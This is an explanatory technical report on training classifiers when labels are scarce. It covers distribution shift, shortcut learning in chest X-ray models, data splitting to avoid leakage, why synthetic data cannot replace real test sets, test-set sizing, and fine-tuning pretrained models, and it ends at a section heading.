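# Training classifiers with few labels: synthetic data, transfer learning and failure under distribution shift

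## How a classifier fails on data unlike its training data

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph of a metal part as "sound" or "defective", or a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most image and text classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable parameters, called weights. Instead of writing the classification rule themselves, developers collect inputs, attach the correct class (the label) to each one, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on those examples.

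Given *n* labelled examples, the procedure searches for a function *f* that makes the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The user cares about the expected loss on new inputs. Relating the loss on the examples to this expected loss requires assuming that the examples are independent draws from a single population of inputs and labels, and that later inputs will come from the same population. The population that the examples come from is the training distribution, and the population that inputs come from in use is the deployment distribution. If the two are the same, a developer can hold back a random fifth of the examples as a test set and treat accuracy on it as a fair estimate of accuracy in use.

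A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, but both may differ from the inputs the classifier receives in use. When they do, several routine procedures fail together, as Moreo (2025) explains in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. Accuracy on held-back data becomes a biased estimate of accuracy in use, predicted probabilities stop matching observed frequencies, and counting the classifier's positive outputs can give a wrong estimate of how common the class is.

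The risk is greatest under label scarcity, when there are too few real examples with known classes to train or test a classifier by ordinary means. Labels can be scarce because the event is rare. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a test set of 3,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, of which three showed emphysema and none showed oedema (fluid in the lungs). Labelling may also require an expert's time. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that collections labelled only by experts often hold fewer than 1,000 images, and they consider large-scale manual relabelling impractical. The big public collections took most of their labels from programs that read radiologists' reports and have trouble with phrases such as "no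 evidence of pneumonia". Privacy rules prevent other data from being shared. Collecting images can also be expensive, because a factory that wants pictures of cracked castings has to wait for castings to crack or break some deliberately.

Developers with few labelled examples can use several substitutes. Augmentation alters real examples in ways meant to keep the label, such as mirroring or dimming a photograph. A simulator renders examples from a model of the scene, and nobody has to label them because the program itself placed any defect there. Generative models produce new images or texts, which count as synthetic data, as does a simulator's output. A model pretrained on a large dataset for another purpose supplies features, so the new task needs fewer labels. Unlabelled data are often plentiful when labels are scarce, and they can show a developer what the inputs in use look like or serve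 as training examples with provisional labels. All these methods make the classifier depend partly on something other than labelled examples from the place where it is used.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P(*x*, *y*) for the training distribution, the probability of meeting input *x* together with label *y*. It factorises in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

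The first form combines how often each input occurs with how likely each label is for that input. The second combines how common each class is with what members of that class look like. A distribution shift is any difference between P and the deployment distribution, Q. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Suppose a company trains a classifier on pictures from a camera that inspects metal brackets, then moves the camera to a second factory with weaker lamps. Dim pictures, rare at the first factory, are now the norm, but the relation between picture and label is unchanged. This is covariate shift, in which the new distribution Q(*x*) differs from the training distribution P(*x*) while Q(*y*|*x*) equals P(*y*|*x*). A classifier that labelled every possible picture correctly would lose no accuracy, but a real one does, because its errors on dim pictures hardly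 affected the average loss in training and now make up most of the total. If some of the new pictures could never have occurred at the first factory (they lie outside the support of the training distribution), P(*y*|*x*) is undefined for them and cannot be compared with Q(*y*|*x*). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift, a change in the relation between picture and label, is then ill-defined.

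Now suppose instead that the lamps are identical but the presses are older, and crack 10% of brackets where the first factory's presses cracked 2%. Cracked brackets look the same as before, and so do sound ones. This is label shift: Q(*y*) differs from P(*y*), while Q(*x*|*y*) equals P(*x*|*y*). The correct probability for a given picture moves all the same, because Bayes' rule gives

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

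A blurred picture that should get a 50% probability of "cracked" at the first factory should get about 84% at the second. So label shift changes the probability of a label given the picture, which covariate shift holds fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) compares the two definitions and calls the difference subtle. It is also hard to see in practice, because an engineer with no labels from the second factory observes only a changed mix of pictures in either case. However, the usual correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training pictures that are common at the new factory, while the one for label shift rescales the classifier's output by the new class frequencies.

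In concept shift, the same input comes to have a different label, so Q(*y*|*x*) differs from P(*y*|*x*). The strict definition also requires Q(*x*) to equal P(*x*). For example, the second factory might supply a customer who rejects any scratch longer than one millimetre, while the first factory's customer accepted scratches of up to three. No number of unlabelled pictures can reveal this difference, so someone has to find out what the new customer accepts.

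A real move changes the lamps, the presses and the customer at once. Weaker lamps change how cracked brackets look, which breaks the assumption behind label shift. Older presses change the probability that a bracket is cracked given its picture, which breaks the assumption behind covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found neither assumption sufficient on its own for common tasks, and analyses a joint shift that includes both kinds. The pure kinds of shift are still useful because each calls for a particular correction.

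### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training for reasons that need not hold in use. Suppose inspectors at the first factory mostly put suspect brackets on a yellow tray and the rest on a grey one before the camera photographed them. The tray's colour matches the label in 95% of training pictures. The presence or absence of a visible crack matches the label in 90% of pictures at any factory, because some cracks are hairline and some oil stains look like cracks. At the second factory, workers use whichever tray is nearest, so its colour matches the label half the time.

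A classifier that relies on the tray scores 95% on held-out test pictures from the first factory but 50% in service, while one that relies on the bracket scores 90% in both cases. A developer who compares them only on the test pictures will choose the one that relies on the tray.

Giving the classifier both clues does not help either. This example assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the two clues err independently. In the training pictures, the clues disagree 14% of the time, and the tray is right in 68% of those cases. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore to follow the tray every time, which gives 95% accuracy, the same as without the bracket. At the second factory, the clues disagree in half of all pictures, and the tray is right in only 10% of those. Where the clues agree, the prediction was correct 99.4% of the time in training but is correct only 90% of the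 time at the second factory, while the classifier's stated confidence stays at 99.4%. In terms of the factorisation, both the probability of a defect given bracket and tray and the mix of pictures have changed, although the standard for a defect has not.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once position no longer went with shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes in the original pictures, so a good score on a test set with the same layout doesn't show which one the network used. A network that relies on a shortcut such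 as position still scores well on held-back examples, whereas one that overfits has learned accidents of its particular training examples and does visibly worse on held-back ones. Similarly, in photographs, networks recognise cows on grass but often miss them on a beach.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem, since another million pictures from the first factory would show the same trays. Geirhos and colleagues made this point about large datasets in general, and it still holds despite the change in methods since 2020. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), modern pretrained image encoders reduce the number of labels needed and raise overall performance in medical imaging, but do not solve the shortcut problem.

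### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

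| Training images | New images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant: the two between NIH and Mount Sinai, and the joint model's drop in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test there could easily have failed to detect a real drop.

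The joint model scored 0.931 on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, higher than its 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone or its 0.733 on NIH images alone. This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. A model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image scores 0.861 on the mixture. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from both places. The metal tokens that technicians lay beside the patient to mark left and right helped it do so, but most regions of an image were enough without them.

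To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut therefore improved the test result but made the model worse elsewhere. Because the experiment varied the split and kept the overall rate fixed, it is much better evidence of cause than the raw comparison between hospitals.

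All three kinds of shift were present in the natural data. Mount Sinai's patients were older (63 years on average, against 47 at NIH), and most of their images came from portable machines on inpatient wards. Pneumonia labels were also far more frequent at Mount Sinai. The group had read 405 Mount Sinai reports by hand and trained a text model on them to label the rest. A positive label meant something different there, because the group counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites applied.

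Eight years later Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on the same NIH collection, again from ImageNet weights and with augmentation, and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks still ranked images fairly well. For the convolutional network, the same type that Zech and colleagues used, mean AUROC over the eight findings shared with Stanford fell from 0.857 to 0.824. Over the ten findings comparable in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, while the NIH labels are noisy. The decision thresholds, tuned on NIH images, transferred much less well. At Stanford the share of oedema cases that the network flagged dropped from 42.4% to 0.8% (one case in 121), and the share of enlarged hearts dropped from 40.9% to 13.6%, although the AUROC for both findings stayed above 0.82. If a new hospital's images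 all receive lower scores, their order can stay the same while almost none of them exceeds the old threshold.

The drop in performance when a classifier is tested on images from a different hospital varies widely between studies. Rafferty and Rajan report that a similar network fell from 0.921 on NIH images to 0.516, hardly better than guessing, on images from Stanford. That result is hard to reconcile with the 0.824 that Chapagai and colleagues found for the same pair of hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan tested against labels from a report-reading program, while Chapagai and colleagues used a consensus of radiologists, and the two groups also prepared their training images differently. The near-chance result may therefore be due as much to the data handling as to the change of hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* found losses of only 0.9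 to 2.7 percentage points of AUROC for networks trained in Boston and tested on the NIH and Stanford collections. *NeuroPlast*, a study of a new network component, reports an intermediate drop for a pneumonia classifier trained on children in Guangzhou, from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. On those images, the classifier still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia but raised a false alarm on about four in ten healthy chests.

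*External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of the algorithms did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 AUROC or more. The model that Hahlbohm and colleagues tested, a detector of blood clots in the lungs, did well at a new hospital in Dresden, with an AUROC of 0.94.

Testing a classifier at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows on the X-ray. One network trained on NIH images scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts this result, from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and a later study that found the same pattern in the Stanford data. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains for this condition, the shortcut can also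 work at other hospitals, and the model can score well there. Zech and colleagues had already warned that such a model could miss emergency department patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet.

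## Describing the operating conditions and reserving real test data

The chest-drain shortcut came to light because researchers scored images with drains and images without them separately. They could do so only because someone had thought of drains and recorded which images showed one. It therefore pays to write down the deployment distribution before training anything: which inputs the classifier will receive, how often, and which of them matter most. Engineers of automated vehicles call such a description an operational design domain. For the imagined bracket camera at its second factory, it might begin like this:

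| Item | Entry for the second factory |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Same camera, weaker lamps |
| Site | One line, three old presses |
| Population | Two sizes of bracket, 70% small |
| Class frequencies | 10% cracked |
| Labelling rule | Any scratch over 1 mm is a defect |
| Nuisance conditions | Oil stains on 15%, trays of either colour |
| Rare cases that matter | Hairline cracks at the bolt hole, about 1 in 1,000 |

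The description of the operating conditions should include how often each condition occurs, because test scores depend on these frequencies. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could get that figure by weighting the result for each species by its real share. The same correction works for any test set whose proportions are wrong, provided every group has some test cases, but the estimate is less certain when a group with few cases has a large weight.

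Some conditions also tend to occur together. If oil stains are most common on the night shift, when the light is worst, then dim pictures of stained brackets are more frequent than multiplying the two separate percentages would indicate. A table with a probability for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, so Wiesbrock specifies the separate frequencies and the main dependencies and computes the rest with an algorithm. Ideally, one would keep dividing the conditions until the classifier's failure rate is about the same for every input in a group. Nobody can do this fully, but he reports that even rough frequencies gave much better estimates than test sets that ignore them.

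Some requirements must hold for each group separately. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector on a train may miss at most one person in 100 million. Suppose it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the groups are equally large, the detector roughly meets the requirement on average but fails it for dark-skinned people, who are half the population.

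Experts can usually state the range of each condition, such as speed or altitude. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider it almost impossible to define in advance how conditions relate to each other when they depend on something as complex as the weather. They instead derive the description from recorded data, and count a condition as inside it if it is close enough to recorded ones. This method covers only what somebody has recorded, but unlabelled pictures from the second factory are cheap to collect and will show things that nobody thought to list.

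*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) sets out two conventions for anything the description leaves out: a permissive definition includes it and a restrictive one excludes it. The restrictive convention is safer when labels are scarce, because under it a bracket of an unlisted third size goes to a human inspector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that limits on the surroundings may not match limits on the data. For example, a minimum lamp brightness does not determine how dark the pictures are, because exposure and the finish of the metal also affect them. Developers should therefore store the conditions with each picture and check both.

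### Splitting by subject, site or date

A random split gives an honest estimate only if the examples are independent, and collections often contain several pictures of the same thing. Suppose there are *k* pictures of one bracket and each goes into the test set with probability *q*. A test picture has no sibling in the training set only if the other *k* − 1 pictures also went into the test set, so the probability that it has at least one is

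$$1-q^{\,k-1}$$

With a fifth of the pictures in the test set, this is 80% for two pictures per bracket and 99.2% for four.

In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to images of single cervical cells cropped from larger microscope images. Cells from the same larger image share its stain, lighting and focus. The group trained the same networks twice, once after splitting the cells at random and once after keeping all cells from each larger image on the same side of the split. In a collection with about four cells per image, the random split raised accuracy by 0.97 percentage points, which hid a quarter of the errors. In another, with about 29 cells per slide, accuracy was 90.5% with the random split and 78.4% with the grouped one.

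The grouped split also leaves fewer different microscope images to train on, so the lower score might reflect less varied training data. To separate the two explanations, Ghosh and colleagues swapped siblings of the test cells into the training set while keeping the test set, the number of training cells and the number of source microscope images fixed. This raised accuracy by 1.73 points, whereas using 43% more microscope images without siblings did not change it. They ran this experiment only on the first collection, so leakage is the likely but unproven cause of the larger gap in the second. They also tried to detect the leak without a new split, but maps of the image regions the network used were the same for leaking and clean models. Erasing most of the readable information about the source image also left the gap unchanged.

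How much a random split overstates a classifier's performance depends on how the developer trained it. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, photographed 172 pieces of household and medical waste from many angles, taking 4,160 pictures. A random split put pictures of 155 of the objects in both the training and test sets. They scored networks by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. A pretrained network, MobileNetV3-L, scored 100% with the random split and 97.9% on objects it had never seen. The same network trained from scratch scored 98.2% and 79.5%. Pretraining therefore raised the score by less than 2 points with the random split but by more than 18 on new objects.

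In medical scans, the overlap between training and test patients is often nearly total. A widely used brain-tumour collection holds 3,064 slices from 233 patients. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images of a benchmark back to this collection, and 95.5% of them had another slice of the same patient in the training set. The effect on accuracy is less predictable. Ghosh and colleagues note that removing heavily contaminated images from the test set in that study hardly changed accuracy, but *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites brain-scan work in which splitting by patient changed it by tens of percentage points. Since nobody can tell in advance how large the effect will be, it is sensible to split by patient every time.

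Developers should split the data by whatever will be new in service. If the classifier will be used on new patients at the same hospital, all images of one patient belong on the same side of the split. If it will be used at new hospitals, the developer should hold out whole hospitals. Jahan and colleagues' pretrained networks scored 15 to 22 points lower on pictures from Dhaka than on unseen objects from their own collection. If the classifier will stay at one site for years, training on the older data and testing on the newest shows the effect of replaced lamps and changed suppliers. Developers can combine these splits, for instance by testing on new patients from a later year.

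No way of splitting the data can fix a collection in which class and source coincide. In the brain-scan collection used by *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), almost all the tumour-free images come from one source. The only remedy is to add tumour-free images from the other sources. Exact and near duplicates need a separate search because they can have different file names or patient numbers. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) used two measures of overlap and found with each that between 1.5% and 2% of ImageNet's test set overlapped with its training images. Automatic matching produces false alarms on brain scans because they all look alike, so someone has to compare the candidate pairs pixel by pixel.

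### Why synthetic data cannot replace the real test set

A developer with a good simulator or image generator might use every real label for training and test on synthetic data. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, analyse what synthetic data can establish about real performance. They consider two classes and assume that the only shift is covariate shift, so the synthetic labels are right. In this report's notation, P is the synthetic distribution, from which the training examples come, and Q is the real one. (The paper swaps the letters.) A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier.

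In the first case the synthetic distribution covers every real input: any set of inputs with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. One can then form the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

which states how much more common an input is in reality than in the synthetic data. If *w* never exceeds some constant *M*, then with high probability

$$\text{excess error on real data}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\varepsilon+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

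Here *n* is the number of synthetic examples, ε measures how closely the best network of the chosen type can match the true probabilities, and *C* depends on the network's flexibility. This is the same rate as for training on real data, apart from a constant factor that grows with √*M*. This holds because a kind of input that is at most *M* times as common in reality as in the synthetic data contributes at most *M* times as much to the real loss as to the synthetic loss.

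A guarantee still holds if the ratio is unbounded, as long as the average of *w*^*s* over the synthetic data is finite for some *s* above 1. The square root then becomes the power 1/(2*t*), where 1/*s* + 1/*t* = 1, so the bound shrinks more slowly as examples are added. If ε is negligible, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples when the ratio is bounded and 256 times as many when *s* = 2.

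Nobody can verify either condition for real photographs. Some generators, such as generative adversarial networks, turn a short list of random numbers into an image, so their outputs probably fill only a thin surface within the space of possible images. This is less clear for diffusion models, which can give some probability to every image.

In the second case the synthetic distribution covers only part of the real one. Suppose the simulator never draws oil stains, and a classifier gives the best possible answer on every bracket the simulator can produce but the worst possible answer on stained ones. Its training loss, synthetic test accuracy, calibration on synthetic data and any other quantity computed from such data would match those of the best classifier, even with infinitely many synthetic pictures. The theorem holds for any network flexible enough to come close to this classifier,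 but it does not show that ordinary training would find it.

In the third case, no real input is covered, so the same construction applies to every real input. A classifier can then be arbitrarily close to both the best possible error on synthetic data and the worst possible error on real data. Where a perfect classifier exists, this means a real error rate close to 100%.

Making the synthetic pictures more realistic does not remove this possibility. Developers often measure realism by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the synthetic inputs to turn their distribution into the real one:

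$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing synthetic inputs *x* with real inputs *x*′. Imagine that each picture is a single brightness value, that the simulator produces only even multiples of 0.001 and that the camera produces only odd ones. If the frequencies match, moving every value by 0.001 turns one distribution into the other, so the distance is at most 0.001. The two still have no value in common, and a classifier that switches its answer between even and odd multiples can be perfect on one and always wrong on the other.

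Such a classifier has to change its answer over a tiny distance, and a Lipschitz condition rules that out. The condition limits how fast a function can change: its values at two inputs may differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's score, whose sign decides the class, and let *f*\*(*x*) be the true log-odds of the label, with Lipschitz constants *L* and *L*\*. Take a synthetic input *x* on which the classifier agrees with the best possible one. Neither function can change sign within the distance

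$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

so the classifier gives the best answer for every real input closer to *x* than that. Its excess error on real data is therefore at most the probability that a real input lies outside all these neighbourhoods, even if the synthetic data contain no real input at all. With similar assumptions, Odunlami and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks with the Wasserstein distance. Applying either bound requires knowing how fast the true label probabilities change, which a developer rarely does. Forcing the network to change slowly also makes it worse at fitting sharp boundaries between classes.

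### What happened with real photographs

To see how much of this matters in practice, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 real ImageNet photographs, 1,300 for each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four image generators used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, while HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated only 1,000 images because of its cost, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images.

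A network learned to tell real photographs from synthetic ones almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic ones look photorealistic. The group then trained classifiers on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Their error rates were as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. If the two kinds of image overlapped substantially, the labels would conflict and no network could do this. The result is strong evidence that networks can treat the two as separate populations, and it shows that selecting a model on synthetic data alone could yield one that fails on nearly every real image. But the group reversed the labels on purpose, and they consider it almost certain that normal training would never produce such a model.

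Ordinary training gave a much more reassuring result. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on synthetic images only, then measured their errors on held-out synthetic and real images. Networks with lower synthetic error also tended to have lower real error, even across very different designs. The relation was strongest for images from the generator Qwen-Image, where r² was 0.92, meaning that a straight line through the synthetic errors accounted for 92% of the variation in the real ones. Since the images themselves do not force this agreement, the group attributes it to the way neural networks generalise. Why they generalise so well remains an open question.

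This correlation is useful when real labels are few, because a developer can use synthetic error to rule out poor designs and settings with little effort and save the real labels for the finalists. The correlation is probably weaker among the finalists, since a high r² is easier to reach across networks that range from poor to good than across a shortlist of similar ones. Even with a high r², a synthetic error of 2% might correspond to a real error of 5% or 25%, and the developer needs real labels to find out which.

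The group's small artificial problems show how much luck can matter when synthetic data cover the real inputs poorly. They gradually moved the synthetic inputs away from the real ones, across the boundary between the classes. At one intermediate distance, the best training runs still reached the lowest possible error on real data, while the worst did no better than guessing. When the synthetic data covered the real inputs, training on them worked about as well as training on real data, but results varied more between runs when there were few examples. The group therefore recommends generating far more synthetic examples than one would collect real ones.

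### How many real examples a test needs

The size of a test set depends mostly on the rarer class. Call a defective bracket a positive, and let the sensitivity *S* be the share of positives that the classifier catches. To estimate *S* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a test needs about

$$n_{+}=\frac{1.96^2\,S(1-S)}{d^2}$$

positives. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 positives. Medical researchers then divide by the share of positives in the population, as *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* does with a method from Buderer. If 1% of brackets are defective, someone has to label about 13,900 randomly drawn brackets to find 139 defects. The formula is slightly optimistic at high sensitivities. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*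 gives 158 positives for the same target, which would mean 15,800 brackets.

A classifier can make no errors on a small test and still miss many positives in use. If it misses a share *m* of all positives, it catches 60 in a row with probability (1 − *m*)^60. This probability is 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so catching all 60 is still compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. By the same standard, ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes 299 positives with no misses. The Hanoi test set described earlier contained three cases of emphysema among its 3,000 X-rays, so a classifier that caught all three might still miss 63% of cases.

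Developers often need to show that a failure rate is below a limit, and this takes more data when the true rate is close to the limit. Wiesbrock's formula gives about 1,550 test cases for showing that a classifier with a true failure rate of 1% is below a 2% limit, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a classifier and a 5% risk of wrongly failing one.

All these numbers refer to independent cases, so ten pictures of one cracked bracket count as one positive. Jahan and colleagues computed their uncertainty by resampling whole objects, which gave an interval of 94.5% to 99.4% for the best network's score of 98.8%. If their 4,160 pictures had been independent, the margin for an accuracy that high would have been about a third of a percentage point.

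### Dividing the labels and finding rare positives

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled defects. Reserving 139 for testing leaves 61 for training. Reserving 70 leaves 130 for training, but widens the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% from 5 to 7 percentage points. Synthetic examples and pretrained models can make up for missing training examples, but Odunlami and colleagues' analysis provides no way to use them in place of missing test examples. This is a reason to set the size of the test first and train with what remains. Jahan and colleagues' results support this order where a suitable pretrained model exists, since their networks did well with five to ten objects per class.

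If there are too few labels for a separate test set, cross-validation can use each labelled example for both training and testing. Jahan and colleagues divided their objects into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been tested once. With so few objects, a single split could have been misleading, since the pretrained networks scored only 89.0% to 93.8% on the hardest group. However, cross-validation evaluates five models, none of which is the final one trained on all the data. It also covers only the places where the data came from, so a new site still needs its own real test cases. The developer also has to choose settings without looking at the test results, because picking the best of many models by test score overstates its performance. Jahan and colleagues chose settings using one object per class, held out from the training groups.

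Labelling 13,900 brackets to find 139 defects may be too expensive. The test set could instead include defects that people have already found, but these are likely to be conspicuous, and a classifier tested on them will seem more sensitive than it is. Extra positives in the test set also inflate the share of alarms that are correct. If a classifier detects 90% of defects and raises false alarms on 5% of sound brackets, 95% of its alarms are correct when half the brackets are defective, but only 15% are when 1% are defective.

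A better method is to look harder where defects are likely, while giving every bracket a known chance of selection. Imagine 100,000 unlabelled pictures with 1,000 defects among them. A rough first classifier marks 5,000 as suspicious, and these contain 800 of the defects. The developer labels a random fifth of the suspicious pictures and a random twentieth of the rest, 5,750 in all, and finds 160 defects in the first group and 10 in the second. Suppose the classifier under test catches 152 of the 160 and 6 of the 10. Simply pooling them gives a sensitivity of 93%. But each defect in the first group stands for 5 and each in the second for 20, so the correct estimate is

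$$\frac{152\times5+6\times20}{160\times5+10\times20}=88\%$$

Labelling only suspicious pictures would have given 95%, because the first classifier had already screened out most of the hard cases. A later section covers importance weighting, which applies similar weights to training examples.

Sampling by group reduces the margin of error only modestly in this example, to about 7 points from about 8 for the same number of labels drawn at random, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ten defects in the second group. A first classifier that missed fewer defects would reduce it further. The second group still has to be sampled, even if it yields few defects, because it contains the ones the first classifier missed. Later sections describe ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, but those methods rely on assumptions about the kind of shift that a labelled random sample does not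 require.

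## Starting from a pretrained model

After reserving a test set, the developer of the bracket classifier may have only a few dozen cracked brackets left for training. A network with random initial weights would have to learn from these what edges, shadows and rust look like, and which of them go with a crack. A pretrained model already computes useful features because its developers trained it on many other images. Some developers train the model to predict the class labels in ImageNet. OpenAI trained its CLIP model to match 400 million images with their captions. In masked autoencoding, the developer hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in, which requires no labels. A later section covers pretraining on synthetic data.

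Such a network has a body, which turns an input *x* into a list of features *g*(*x*), and a head, which combines the features into a score for each class. The old head is of no use for brackets, so the developer attaches a new one to the old body:

$$f(x)=v^{\top}g_{\theta}(x)$$

Here *v* stands for the weights of the head and θ for those of the body, which start at their pretrained values θ₀.

### Methods of adapting the weights

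With frozen features, also known as linear probing, the body keeps its pretrained weights and the developer trains only the head:

$$\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(v^{\top}g_{\theta_0}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

If the body produces 768 features, a two-class head has 769 numbers to fit, one weight per feature plus a constant. A few dozen examples can be enough to fit them if the developer also penalises large weights. But the head can only recombine what the body already computes, so it can't detect hairline cracks if no feature reflects them.

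Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, in small steps that reduce the average loss *L* on the labelled examples:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta}L,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\lambda\,\nabla_{v}L$$

The learning rate λ sets the size of each step. The body can now learn a feature for hairline cracks, but the developer is fitting millions of weights to a few dozen pictures.

Between these extremes, a developer can train some parts of the body faster than others. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, give each block of layers *b* its own learning rate:

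$$\lambda_b=\eta_b\,\lambda_b^{0}$$

where λ_b⁰ is a standard rate and the multiplier η_b is above 1 for blocks that need to change a lot and 0 for blocks that stay frozen. They choose the multipliers with an evolutionary search, which keeps the best of many trial configurations and recombines them. Every trial needs labelled examples to score it, so with few labels the search may well pick a configuration that was merely lucky.

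Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+AC$$

If *W*₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, *A* might have 768 rows and 8 columns, and *C* might have 8 rows and 768 columns. The correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in *W*₀. The correction starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained network. The low rank restricts the directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can move in them.

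Another method runs the two procedures above in sequence, first training the head on frozen features and then fine-tuning all the weights. It differs from plain fine-tuning only in that the head is already trained when fine-tuning begins.

Finally, the developer can average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here θ₁ is the fine-tuned body and α lies between 0 and 1. The same formula applies to the head. The "before" model's head can be trained on frozen features or, with CLIP, built from the class names. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. This can fail, because weights halfway between two good networks can form a bad one, but it is more likely to work when fine-tuning has moved the weights only a little. The best α depends on the size of the shift, so a developer without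 labels from the new factory has to guess α.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

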